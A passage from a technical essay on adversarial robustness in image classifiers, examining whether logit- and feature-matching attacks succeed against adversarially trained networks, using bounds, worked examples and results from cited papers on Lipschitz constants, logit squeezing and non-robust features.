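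Such pictures show that plain inversion misses some matches. Because the search started from noise and had no limit on distance, the pictures aren't evidence that any match is close to a real picture of another class.

A network can also resist norm-limited matching without producing recognisable inversions. Feather and colleagues tested two modified AlexNets whose robustness did not come from adversarial training. One filtered out fine detail before reducing the resolution of its inner layers, and the other began with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex. Both resisted the norm-limited feature adversaries of Sabour and colleagues better than an ordinary AlexNet did. But when matches were made without a norm limit, people recognised those from the first network far more often than those from the second. Inverted images are therefore an unreliable guide to how well a network resists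 a matching attack, but most later work on robust networks has studied them.

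## Does failure to match features show that logits cannot be matched?

After describing how logit matching defeats the noise test, Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the attack would "probably not be effective" if the test ran on a robust classifier. They based this on a finding they credited to Engstrom and colleagues, that it is hard to match the "logit representation" of a picture from another class on adversarially trained models. They left the experiment as an exercise for the reader.

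Engstrom and colleagues had matched the features R(x), not the logits. Mądry is an author of both papers, so the wording may just be a loose summary. Still, an attacker can fail to match one of the two and succeed in matching the other.

### From features to logits, but not back

The final layer computes z(x) = W R(x) + b. When we compare an altered picture x' with its target x_t, the constant b cancels:

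z(x') − z(x_t) = W ( R(x') − R(x_t) )

The logit difference is at most σ times as long as the feature difference, where σ is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. So close features give close logits unless σ is very large, and identical features give identical logits.

Logits can match even when features do not, if W maps the difference in features to zero. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with logits R₁ + R₂ and −(R₁ + R₂). A target with features (3, 4) and a picture with features (7, 0) both have logits (7, −7), but their feature vectors are 5.66 apart. On the plot of Engstrom and colleagues, where 0 is a perfect match, the residual would be 1.13, so this perfect logit match would look like a complete failure.

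The ResNet-50 in the experiment has 2,048 features, and Restricted ImageNet has nine classes. The weight matrix W therefore has nine rows, so at least 2,039 independent directions in feature space leave the logits unchanged. Any image that matches the features exactly also matches the logits, but many other images might match only the logits. Logit matching is thus the easier task, and the feature experiment doesn't show how hard it is.

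Feather and colleagues observed the same asymmetry across whole networks. An image that closely matched its target at one layer also matched it at every later layer, but the earlier layers generally still differed.

### How much freedom do the ignored directions give?

Counting the ignored directions may exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because a direction only helps if a small change to the picture can move the features along it. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think this count does exaggerate the advantage. Neural collapse is a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network has fitted its training pictures. The features of each class gather around their average, and these class averages, measured from the overall average, line up with the rows of W.

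If the collapse were complete, the features of training pictures would differ only in directions that affect the logits. Two training pictures with the same logits would have the same features, so matching logits would be nearly the same task as matching features.

Su and colleagues found neural collapse in adversarially trained networks too, for clean and perturbed training pictures, although the features varied more within each class than in standard networks. The collapse was much weaker under TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed pictures. Their evidence comes from training pictures and attacks that maximise the classification loss. A matching attack on a test picture has a different objective and might move the features in directions in which those of training pictures hardly vary.

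The number of classes also matters. On the full ImageNet dataset, W has 1,000 rows, so at least 1,048 feature directions still have no effect on the logits, but the attacker now has to match 1,000 numbers instead of nine. When Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed pictures from ImageNet logits, they generally recovered colours, textures and backgrounds, but not left-right orientation, precise positions or the exact number of objects. Matching all 1,000 logits may therefore require copying much of the target's appearance, while matching nine probably requires copying far less.

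### A close match forces the label

A better argument for the prediction relies on labels rather than features. If x' matches the target's logits exactly, the classifier gives both the same label. So if the classifier labels the target correctly, only pictures that the attacker can get misclassified can match it.

Real attacks leave a residual r = ||z(x') − z(x_t)||, so the argument needs an approximate version. Let t be the target's label, m its logit gap, and e = z(x') − z(x_t) the remaining error. For any other class j,

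z_t(x') − z_j(x') = [ z_t(x_t) − z_j(x_t) ] + (e_t − e_j)

The term in square brackets is at least m, by the definition of the logit gap. The error term can't be lower than −√2 · r, because (e_t − e_j)² ≤ 2(e_t² + e_j²) ≤ 2r². Together these give

z_t(x') − z_j(x') ≥ m − √2 · r

If r is below m/√2, the right-hand side is positive for every j, and the classifier returns the label t.

In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) used the same inequality to compare a picture with its perturbed copy and calculate how large a change must be before it could alter the label. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives their condition with the same factor of √2.

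For a target with a logit gap of 5, the threshold is 5/√2, or about 3.54. For a gap of 1, it is about 0.71. A residual of 2 therefore guarantees the target's label in the first case but not in the second, so we can conclude little from a residual unless we also know the target's gap. The threshold can't be any higher, because if the target's logits are (6, 1, 0), the logits (3.5, 3.5, 0) are exactly 5/√2 away and their top two classes tie.

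The inequality also limits how close an attacker can get when the label can't be changed. In the earlier example, the real dog had logits (2, 6, 1) for cat, dog and truck, and the unaltered cat had (7, 3, 0), which is 5.92 away. Suppose that no permitted change can stop the classifier from labelling the cat picture "cat". The real dog's "dog" logit exceeds its "cat" logit by 4, so the altered picture's logits must stay at least 4/√2, or 2.83, from the dog's. The bound still allows the attacker to cover more than half the original distance. If the attacker chose a less clear dog picture, whose "dog" logit exceeded its "cat" logit by only 0.2, the minimum distance would drop to 0.14. An attack can therefore leave a small residual without changing the label, so an experiment should report how often the label changed as well as how close the logits came.

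### Robust accuracy as a ceiling on matching

Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives an upper limit on the share of pictures for which an attacker can match the logits of a correctly labelled target from another class. The limit applies to exact matches and to any match with a residual below m/√2. The table gives this limit for the ResNet-50 networks of Engstrom and colleagues at an ℓ2 budget of 3.

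| Dataset | Network | Correct under PGD | Ceiling on matches | Wrong without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | robust | 81.91% | 18.09% | 7.61% |
| ImageNet | robust | 35.16% | 64.84% | 42.10% |
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 4.74% | 95.26% | 1.99% |
| ImageNet | standard | 0.13% | 99.87% | 23.87% |

On Restricted ImageNet, the ceiling is low enough to support the prediction at this budget, because PGD changed the label of only about 11% of the pictures that the robust network had labelled correctly. On the full dataset, it changed the label of 39% of such pictures, and the network mislabelled many others even without an attack, so the ceiling of almost 65% gives little evidence about whether matching would work.

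Tramèr and colleagues ran their attack on a different dataset, CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For that setting, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured robust accuracies of 44.04% for Mądry's network and 49.25% for one from Engstrom and colleagues. The ceilings on the attack's success rate are then about 56% and 51%. The attack is very unlikely to keep the 100% success rate it had on a standard classifier, but it could still have worked on about half the pictures on the networks available in 2020.

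All these figures are for test pictures. Su and colleagues note that robust networks can label even perturbed training pictures with 100% accuracy. In that case, the ceiling for training pictures would be close to zero.

### Why the true ceiling may be higher

A stronger attack may lower any measured robust accuracy, which would raise the ceiling on matching. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack, tested it on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Plain adversarial training held up better than many other defences, with Mądry's CIFAR-10 network losing three points.

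Croce and Hein also tested a robust ImageNet network from Engstrom and colleagues at the ℓ2 budget of 3. Its reported robust accuracy was 35.09%, but AutoAttack left only 28.3%, which would raise the ceiling on matching to 71.7%. They used 1,000 images, on which clean accuracy was also slightly lower than on the full test set, so the sample may explain part of the drop. Robust accuracy also depended on the attack's loss. On the same images, their improved version of PGD left 31.5% with the cross-entropy loss and 28.3% with a targeted loss based on ratios of logit differences.

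Against the networks of Engstrom and colleagues, 100 steps of PGD did little more than 20. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because Croce and Hein found that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps. Running the same attack for longer may not reveal what a different loss or step size would find.

A matching attack might produce wrong labels that PGD missed. If it succeeded on 25% of the Restricted ImageNet pictures, the inequality would still hold, but the 81.91% figure would be wrong.

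Only a proof that no permitted change can alter a picture's predicted label puts an upper bound on the success of every possible attack. Such proofs have tended to cover much smaller changes than attacks are usually allowed to make. On photographs of house numbers, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee the label of more than half the test pictures against changes with an ℓ2 length of 0.029. The usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are the same size, is 0.5.

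### Some wrong label or a chosen one

The ceiling can also overestimate what the attacker can do. Robust accuracy counts a picture as lost if the attacker can produce any wrong label, while a close match must produce the target's label. Tramèr and colleagues point out in a footnote that a model that resists untargeted attacks also resists targeted ones. The converse isn't true, because a small change might make the classifier label a wolf-like dog "cat" even if no equally small change could make it label the dog "crab".

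For Restricted ImageNet, the difference could be large. Suppose the attacker must match a target from a class chosen at random from the other eight. The ceiling stays at 18.09% if every vulnerable picture can be misclassified as any of the eight, but falls to about 2.3% if each can be misclassified as only one.

*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports, for each network, the ℓ∞ budget at which the best attack reduced accuracy to about 50% on 1,000 images.

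| Network | Any wrong label | A chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's robust network, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Mądry's robust network, MNIST | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0006 | 0.002 |

On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, forcing a chosen label took about twice the perturbation budget needed to cause a misclassification. The usual budget of 8/255 (0.031) is close to what a misclassification required, but only about half of what a chosen label required. On MNIST the two budgets were almost the same, so the extra perturbation needed to force a chosen label depends heavily on the dataset and the network.

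How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who only needs a wrong label that passes a detector can try targets from every class and keep whichever works, so the ceiling based on any wrong label applies. The ceiling is lower if the attacker needs a specific label, such as "dog".

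## Is the resistance explained by outputs that change slowly and lie closer together?

Robust accuracy limits how often logit matching can succeed, but it doesn't explain why the attack fails. The simplest explanation is that adversarial training penalises large changes in the output within the perturbation budget, so the logits can't move far enough to match those of another image. But robust networks also produce smaller logits that lie closer together, which makes matching easier because the logits don't have to move as far.

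### How far the logits can move

Suppose that, in some region around a picture x, the logits never change by more than L times the size of the change to the picture:

||z(x') − z(x)|| ≤ L · ||x' − x||

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the logits in that region. A perfect match requires z(x') = z(x_t), so the perturbation must be at least

||x' − x|| ≥ ||z(x_t) − z(x)|| / L

If the attacker accepts a residual r, the numerator shrinks by r.

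In the earlier example, the logits of the cat and the dog were 5.92 apart. If L is 2 for changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, a match needs a perturbation of at least 2.96. With a budget of 0.5, the logits can move by at most 1, which leaves a residual of at least 4.92. If L is 20, the minimum perturbation falls to 0.30, which is inside the budget, so the inequality no longer rules out a match. A match still may not exist, because a large L only means the logits can move quickly in some direction, which may not be towards the target.

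There is a theoretical reason to expect L to fall under adversarial training. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, who also devised the noise test, proves that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to adding the operator norm of the Jacobian to the training loss as a penalty. The Jacobian is the matrix that lists how fast each logit changes with each colour value. Its operator norm is the largest change in the logits per unit of perturbation, so for very small regions it equals L.

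The proof requires that the perturbations stay where the network is exactly linear, that the attack's step size tend to infinity, and that the attack maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack maximises the cross-entropy loss instead, so the theorem covers a closely related method.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the theorem. Adversarial training greatly reduced the factors by which the Jacobian of the features R(x) stretches perturbations, measured at 200 test images and their perturbed copies. Because this Jacobian is of the features, the result is relevant to feature matching as well as logit matching. Networks trained with an explicit penalty on the Jacobian near the data, and without adversarial training, were as robust as adversarially trained ones.

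### Sensitivity in standard and robust networks

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured sensitivity directly. For each test picture, they used a version of PGD to search the ℓ∞ budget for the x' that maximises

||f(x) − f(x')||₁ / ||x − x'||_∞

where f is the classifier's output vector and the numerator adds up the absolute changes in all its entries. They then averaged the result over the test pictures. The budget was 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

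| Dataset | Training | Sensitivity | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | standard | 425.71 | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | gradient penalty | 28.53 | 21.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 26.23 | 43.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, strong penalty | 13.05 | 48.58% |
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 32,228.51 | 7.89% |
| Restricted ImageNet | TRADES, weak penalty | 2,144.66 | 79.90% |
| Restricted ImageNet | adversarial | 287.97 | 82.25% |

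Adversarial training reduced sensitivity by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) also reports lower values for adversarial training methods than for standard training.

Sensitivity alone doesn't determine robustness. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with a gradient penalty was almost as insensitive as the adversarially trained one but had only half its robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained with weak TRADES was seven times as sensitive as the adversarially trained one but almost as robust.

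These figures also can't serve as L in the inequality above. PGD may miss the steepest direction, so the true constant may be higher, and the perturbation needed for a match may be smaller than these figures would give. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) avoids this problem by computing guaranteed upper bounds on L around a picture, but it compares a standard network with one trained to have a small Jacobian, not with an adversarially trained one.

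The pictures are far enough apart that a classifier doesn't have to be sensitive to small perturbations. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test picture was at least 0.220 away, in the ℓ∞ norm, from every training picture of another class, which is about seven times the usual perturbation budget. They proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier labels every picture correctly, even after any perturbation of up to r. Their classifier scores each class by the picture's distance from the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score, so no score can change faster than 1/r per unit of perturbation.

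### A classifier with two features

An invented example shows how slower-changing outputs and shorter distances between them combine. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the classifier computes a single score whose sign gives the label. The source is (1, 0.1) and the target is (−1, −0.1).

Suppose standard training produces the score x₁ + 10x₂. The source scores 2 and the target −2, so the attacker has to lower the score by 4. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can lower x₁ and x₂ by ε each, which lowers the score by 11ε. Matching the target therefore requires ε = 4/11, or about 0.36.

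Now train the classifier against perturbations of up to 0.4. With non-negative weights w₁ and w₂, the source's score after the worst perturbation is

w₁(1 − 0.4) + w₂(0.1 − 0.4) = 0.6w₁ − 0.3w₂

Any weight on x₂ lowers this worst-case score, because the attacker can more than cancel the feature's signal of 0.1. A negative weight lowers it further, so training sets w₂ to zero. The score is then x₁, which is 1 for the source and −1 for the target, so a match needs a perturbation of 2.

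| Score | Distance between scores | Score change per unit of ε | Perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 10x₂ | 4 | 11 | 0.36 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1x₁ + x₂ | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.36 |

Adversarial training halves the distance between the scores, which on its own would make matching easier. But it also makes the scores change 11 times more slowly as the input changes, so the required perturbation grows by a factor of 5.5.

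The last row is the standard score divided by ten. Its sensitivity is close to the robust score's, and its source and target are even closer together than the robust score's, but it is exactly as easy to match as the original standard score. The difficulty of matching depends on the distance between source and target relative to the sensitivity.

The result also depends on the size of the perturbations used in training. If they were below 0.1, the second feature would still raise the worst-case score, so training would not push the model to drop it.

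### Smaller logits and smaller gaps

Real robust networks show the same combination of smaller distances and lower sensitivity. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, treated the network as linear near a picture and estimated the ℓ∞ perturbation needed to change its label from y to j:

ε ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ||∇z_y − ∇z_j||₁

The numerator is the lead of the true class, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which a perturbation can reduce that lead. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the denominator much more. They attribute the smaller leads to the cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A network that often mislabels attacked pictures during training can therefore lower its loss by being less confident.

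For a robust CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the formula predicted 54.97% accuracy. Actual accuracy was about 56% under single-step attacks but only 45.84% under 20-step PGD, so the linear estimate is too optimistic for the stronger attack.

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues examined the logits in more detail in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Their robust CIFAR-10 network had 74.0% accuracy on clean images and 41.5% under attack, compared with 94.5% and 0% for the standard network.

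In the standard CIFAR-10 network, the largest logits were distributed roughly symmetrically around a high average. In the robust network, most of these logits were small, with a long tail of larger values. The distribution of the robust network's logit gaps peaked near zero, and few gaps exceeded 5. The contrast was similar on CIFAR-100, although the standard network's gaps were smaller there than on CIFAR-10.

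Within the robust network, pictures with larger logit gaps were more likely to keep their correct label under attack. The formula allows for this even though robust networks have smaller gaps on average. A larger gap usually means that the attacker has further to go within the same network, but differences in sensitivity between networks can outweigh differences in gaps. The standard network, for example, had larger gaps than the robust one but no robustness.

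Very small gaps are common in many kinds of network. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) found that the share of pictures with a gap below some small value grows roughly in proportion to that value. This held across many architectures and datasets, including adversarially trained networks and networks trained on shuffled labels. Each of these networks therefore has some pictures that are easy to push across a class boundary, but this is poor evidence that their logits can be made to match those of a clear example of another class.

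### Why small logits can't be the cause

Suppose a developer multiplies every logit of a network by a positive constant c. The matching objective becomes

||c·z(x') − c·z(x_t)||² = c² · ||z(x') − z(x_t)||²

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant c doesn't change which x' comes closest to the target logits, so an attacker who can match the original logits within the budget can match the scaled ones with the same image. The Lipschitz constant and the distance between the logit vectors both change by a factor of c, so the minimum perturbation in the inequality stays the same. PGD's steps also stay the same, apart from rounding errors, because they use only the gradient's signs or direction.

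Dividing all the logits by ten also divides the residual by ten, which could look like a better match. This is another reason to judge a residual against the target's logit gap.

Developers often use this scaling, dividing a network's logits by a constant called the temperature, so that its probabilities better reflect how often it is right. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard of that name, reports that most robust CIFAR-10 networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations are underconfident and work best with a temperature below one, which makes their logits larger. Without this correction, their probabilities were off by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the standard network. The correction does not change the predicted labels or help an attacker match another class's logits.

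*RobustBench* also measures sensitivity after rescaling each output vector to length 1, to remove the effect of scale and count only changes in direction. Among networks of the same architecture, the standard one was the most sensitive at every layer. The robust ones differed considerably on the raw measure, and two of the most robust were among the most sensitive in their middle layers. After rescaling, all the robust networks had sensitivities of the same order of magnitude. Scale therefore explains some of the raw differences between robust networks, but not their advantage over the standard one.

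Seguin and colleagues tested the role of logit sizes with distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's logits. They trained their students only on unperturbed pictures. A student of the robust teacher reached 30.4% robust accuracy. The researchers then built hybrid targets, which kept the robust teacher's logit values for each picture but assigned them to classes in a standard teacher's order. The sizes and gaps of the logits were unchanged, but the hybrid student had 87.86% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

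In a related test, the researchers shuffled all but the largest of the robust teacher's logits before using them as the student's targets. The student reached 13.3% robust accuracy, but this fell to 0.1% when they also corrected the teacher's wrong answers. They concluded that the robustness left after shuffling came mainly from information about which classes the teacher confused.

Small logits aren't necessary for robustness either. Late in adversarial training, the largest logits on CIFAR-10 training images came to resemble those of a standard network, but the network stayed robust. The largest logits on test images remained mostly small.

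### Defences that only shrink logits

If small logits caused robustness, developers could train for them directly and skip the compute-heavy attacks used in adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues proposed logit squeezing, which adds a penalty on large logits to the training loss. Label smoothing instead changes the training labels to discourage large gaps between logits. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.2, the target probability is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the others.

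Early results for label smoothing were promising. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) reported that label smoothing alone made a CIFAR-10 network nearly as robust to ten-step PGD as one trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argued that smoothing helps, at least against gradient-based attacks, because it also reduces the differences between the logits' gradients.

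Shafahi and colleagues found that 40 steps of PGD reduced accuracy on MNIST to zero when either method was used alone. Label smoothing reduced the gradient differences, but the logit gaps also shrank enough to cancel the benefit. The scale argument would predict this for a network that merely learned smaller outputs.

Adding random noise to the training images changed the result. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and strong logit squeezing kept 52.30% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 45.84% for Mądry's adversarially trained network. With 1,000 steps, the squeezed network's accuracy fell to 40.94%.

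Mosbach and colleagues had already trained similar networks with squeezing and noise, and attacked them with larger steps and many random restarts. The attacks used perturbation budgets of 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, default PGD | Accuracy, strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logit squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 5.0% |
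| MNIST | adversarial | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | logit squeezing with noise | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial | 16.0% | 6.7% |

Under the default attack, squeezing appeared to beat adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The stronger attack reversed the order, because much of squeezing's apparent robustness was gradient masking. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) likewise found that restricting the logits did not give enough robustness against strong attacks without adversarial training, but could improve it when the two were combined.

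Controlling sensitivity and logit gaps together works better. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) describes MNIST networks whose structure guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1,000 with respect to ℓ∞ changes. Training pushed the true class ahead by a margin of 100 or 300, which is 1,000 times a perturbation of 0.1 or 0.3. A constant this high does no harm if the margins are large enough, and these networks gained provable robustness without training on any adversarial examples.

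### Beyond the training budget

Matching is hard within the budget because the logits change slowly relative to the distance between them. This doesn't explain why Engstrom and colleagues' robust network resisted feature matching well beyond its training radius of 3. The inequality holds only where L is a valid bound, and adversarial training tests the network only on perturbations within the budget.

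In the two-feature example, suppose the score equals 1 whenever x₁ is at least 0.6, equals −1 whenever x₁ is at most 0.59, and falls steeply in between. No perturbation of up to 0.4 changes the score of the source or the target, so the source's worst-case score is 1, compared with 0.6 when the score is simply x₁. The adversarial objective therefore does not penalize the steep drop. But the attacker can match the target with a perturbation of 0.41, instead of the 2 needed when the score is x₁.

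Roth and colleagues similarly describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant around each class, with sharp transitions between classes. They also found that adversarial training enlarged the regions around real pictures in which the network is linear, but not those around inputs made of uniformly random colour values.

The score x₁ resists matching up to five times its training budget for a different reason. Training removed the feature that a small perturbation could imitate, and the source and target differ by 2 in the feature that remains. If real networks behave the same way, their resistance beyond the budget depends on which features they use, and measuring sensitivity around each picture can't identify those features.

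## Do robust networks rely on features that a small perturbation cannot imitate?

In the two-feature example, adversarial training dropped a feature that a small change could reverse and kept one that only a large change could alter. According to the feature explanation, something similar happens in real networks. Standard networks rely partly on patterns that predict the class well but that tiny changes can reverse, and adversarial training discourages networks from using them. The remaining patterns change only when the picture changes visibly, so an attacker who wants to give a cat picture a dog's logits has to make it look at least partly like a dog.

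Reliance on features that a small perturbation cannot imitate would explain why the robust network resisted feature matching well beyond its training radius. There is good evidence that standard networks use fragile patterns and that adversarial training discourages their use. It is less clear that every change large enough to alter the remaining patterns would be visible to people.

### Predictive patterns that small changes can reverse

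Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call any function f that turns a picture into a number a feature. Each entry of R(x) is a feature in this sense, but so is a measure of how furry the picture looks. They take two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature's usefulness, with and without an attacker, is then

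without: E[ y · f(x) ]

with: E[ min_{δ∈S} y · f(x + δ) ]

where S is the set of permitted changes. A useful non-robust feature has a positive value without an attacker and a negative one with an attacker.

Suppose half the inputs in the two-feature example are (1, 0.1) with label 1, and half are (−1, −0.1) with label −1. After rescaling, both features always equal the label, so both have a usefulness of 1 and work equally well for standard training. If an attacker can change each input by 0.4, the first feature's usefulness falls to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the second's falls to (0.1 − 0.4)/0.1 = −3.

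Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation budget, so the definition alone doesn't predict resistance to perturbations larger than the training budget. A network can resist those only if the features that survive training are also much harder to reverse than training requires.

### Two rebuilt training sets

Ilyas and colleagues built new training sets to test whether fragile patterns matter in real data. For the first set, they paired each CIFAR-10 training picture x with another training picture chosen at random. They changed the random picture, with no limit on the size of the change, until its features on a robust network were close to those of x, and gave the result the label of x. The result kept patterns from the random picture that the robust network ignored, but these were no longer related to the label.

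They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the standard way, without adversarial examples. As a control, they repeated the procedure with features from a standard network. The last two columns of the table give accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

| Training method and pictures | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
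| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, rebuilt from robust features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, rebuilt from standard features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Removing patterns from the data was enough for standard training to produce a fairly robust network. The robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking, since attacks with up to 2,500 steps and a different loss lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. But the new network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one, so training on the rebuilt pictures reproduced only part of the effect.

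In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the fragile patterns and made the visible ones useless. They perturbed each picture slightly so that a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then stored the picture under that label. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat", so the whole training set would seem mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

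| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, unaltered pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Wrong label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative. If all dogs in the training set are labelled "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will classify ordinary test dogs as frogs. The network's 43.7% accuracy therefore has to come from patterns in the perturbations, which had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. With random labels, the perturbations may also have shifted some robust features slightly towards the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis that traced a small part of the accuracy to this.

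So a small perturbation can give a standard network real evidence of another class. This probably helps explain why logit matching works so easily on standard networks, although neither experiment matched logits. Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed some that contain no predictive patterns. A matching attack might also exploit the weaknesses behind those examples.

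### How adversarial training reweights features

Ilyas and colleagues also solved a simple case in which two classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Standard training gives the score μᵀΣ⁻¹x, so if the features vary independently, each feature's weight is its mean divided by its variance. With means of 1 and 0.1 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the score is x₁ + 10x₂, the same score that standard training gives in the two-feature example.

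They proved that adversarial training with a small ℓ2 budget learns the same means but replaces each variance s with

s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where 1/λ tends to grow with the budget. (The proof uses a slightly relaxed version of the training problem.) If λ is 10, the variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and the variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The weights change from 1 and 10 to about 0.84 and 0.73.

An attacker who starts at the mean of one class and wants to match the score of the other class's mean needs an ℓ2 change of 0.40 against the standard score and 1.64 against the robust score. Adversarial training cut the fragile feature's weight by a factor of almost 14 but did not remove it, so a real robust network may also keep some dependence on patterns that small changes can imitate.

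### A preference for features that people use

A prior is a preference that a designer builds into a model before it sees any data. For example, convolutional layers make a network treat an object similarly wherever it appears in the picture. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as another such prior. People ignore small perturbations, so a network that has to ignore them too should tend to use features more like the ones people use. Nanda and colleagues later called this a "human prior".

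Besides inversion, Engstrom and colleagues changed pictures to make a single entry of R(x) as large as possible. On the robust network, maximising a given entry produced the same recognisable concept from different starting pictures, and the test pictures with the highest values for that entry also showed the concept. On the standard network, the results often looked meaningless or much like the starting picture.

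This is suggestive, but a network can share one kind of insensitivity with people without using the same features they do. Suppose every ship picture in a training set had a broad, bright band along its left edge. A network could use the band to recognise ships and resist small changes to it, but a person wouldn't mistake a cat for a ship because the picture had such a band. A network can resist matching as long as imitating the target takes a large change, even if the result doesn't look like the target.

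### Do matched features carry over to other networks?

If robust and standard networks rely on different features, a perturbation that makes one picture's features match another's on one type of network should often fail to do so on the other. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this on ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They used ten target pictures and 990 starting pictures, all from different classes, and ResNet-50 source networks trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0 to 5. On each source network, they perturbed every starting picture by up to 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm to bring its features close to those of each target.

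They then ran the 9,900 perturbed images through other networks, none of them adversarially trained, and measured the cosine similarity between each image's features and the target's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Receiving network | Source budget 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.449 | 0.404 |
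| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.383 | 0.333 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.226 | 0.112 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.120 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.581 | 0.566 |

The relevant comparison is within each row, because unrelated pictures may already have fairly similar features on some networks. On every receiving network, matches carried over best from slightly robust sources. Attacks that aimed only at a chosen label showed a similar pattern. With the most effective loss, 40.0% of attacks made on a standard source made VGG-16 predict the chosen label, compared with 78.8% for a source budget of 0.1 and 62.4% for a budget of 1.

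Springer and colleagues suggest that slightly robust networks share features with many standard networks, while highly robust ones ignore many of the fragile features that standard networks use. This fits the feature explanation. But with perturbations limited to 16/255, the match may also be worse on a highly robust source network, leaving less to transfer. The table gives similarities only for the receiving networks, so it can't separate these two causes.

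Attacks on robust receiving networks give clearer evidence. Perturbations made on standard sources did not transfer to networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, even though they were larger than the perturbations used in training. The success rate rose substantially as the source network became more robust. All the attacks had the same budget, so the robust networks responded to different changes from those that fool standard networks, rather than just being less sensitive to every kind of change.

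Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples transfer between standard networks because different networks learn similar non-robust features. But Springer and colleagues found that feature matches made on one standard network mostly transferred poorly to others, which suggests that standard networks share only a few of these features.

### Matched pictures depend on how the search is set up

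Much of the evidence for human-like features comes from pictures that a search produced, and Nanda and colleagues showed how strongly the search can influence them. Their loss has two parts:

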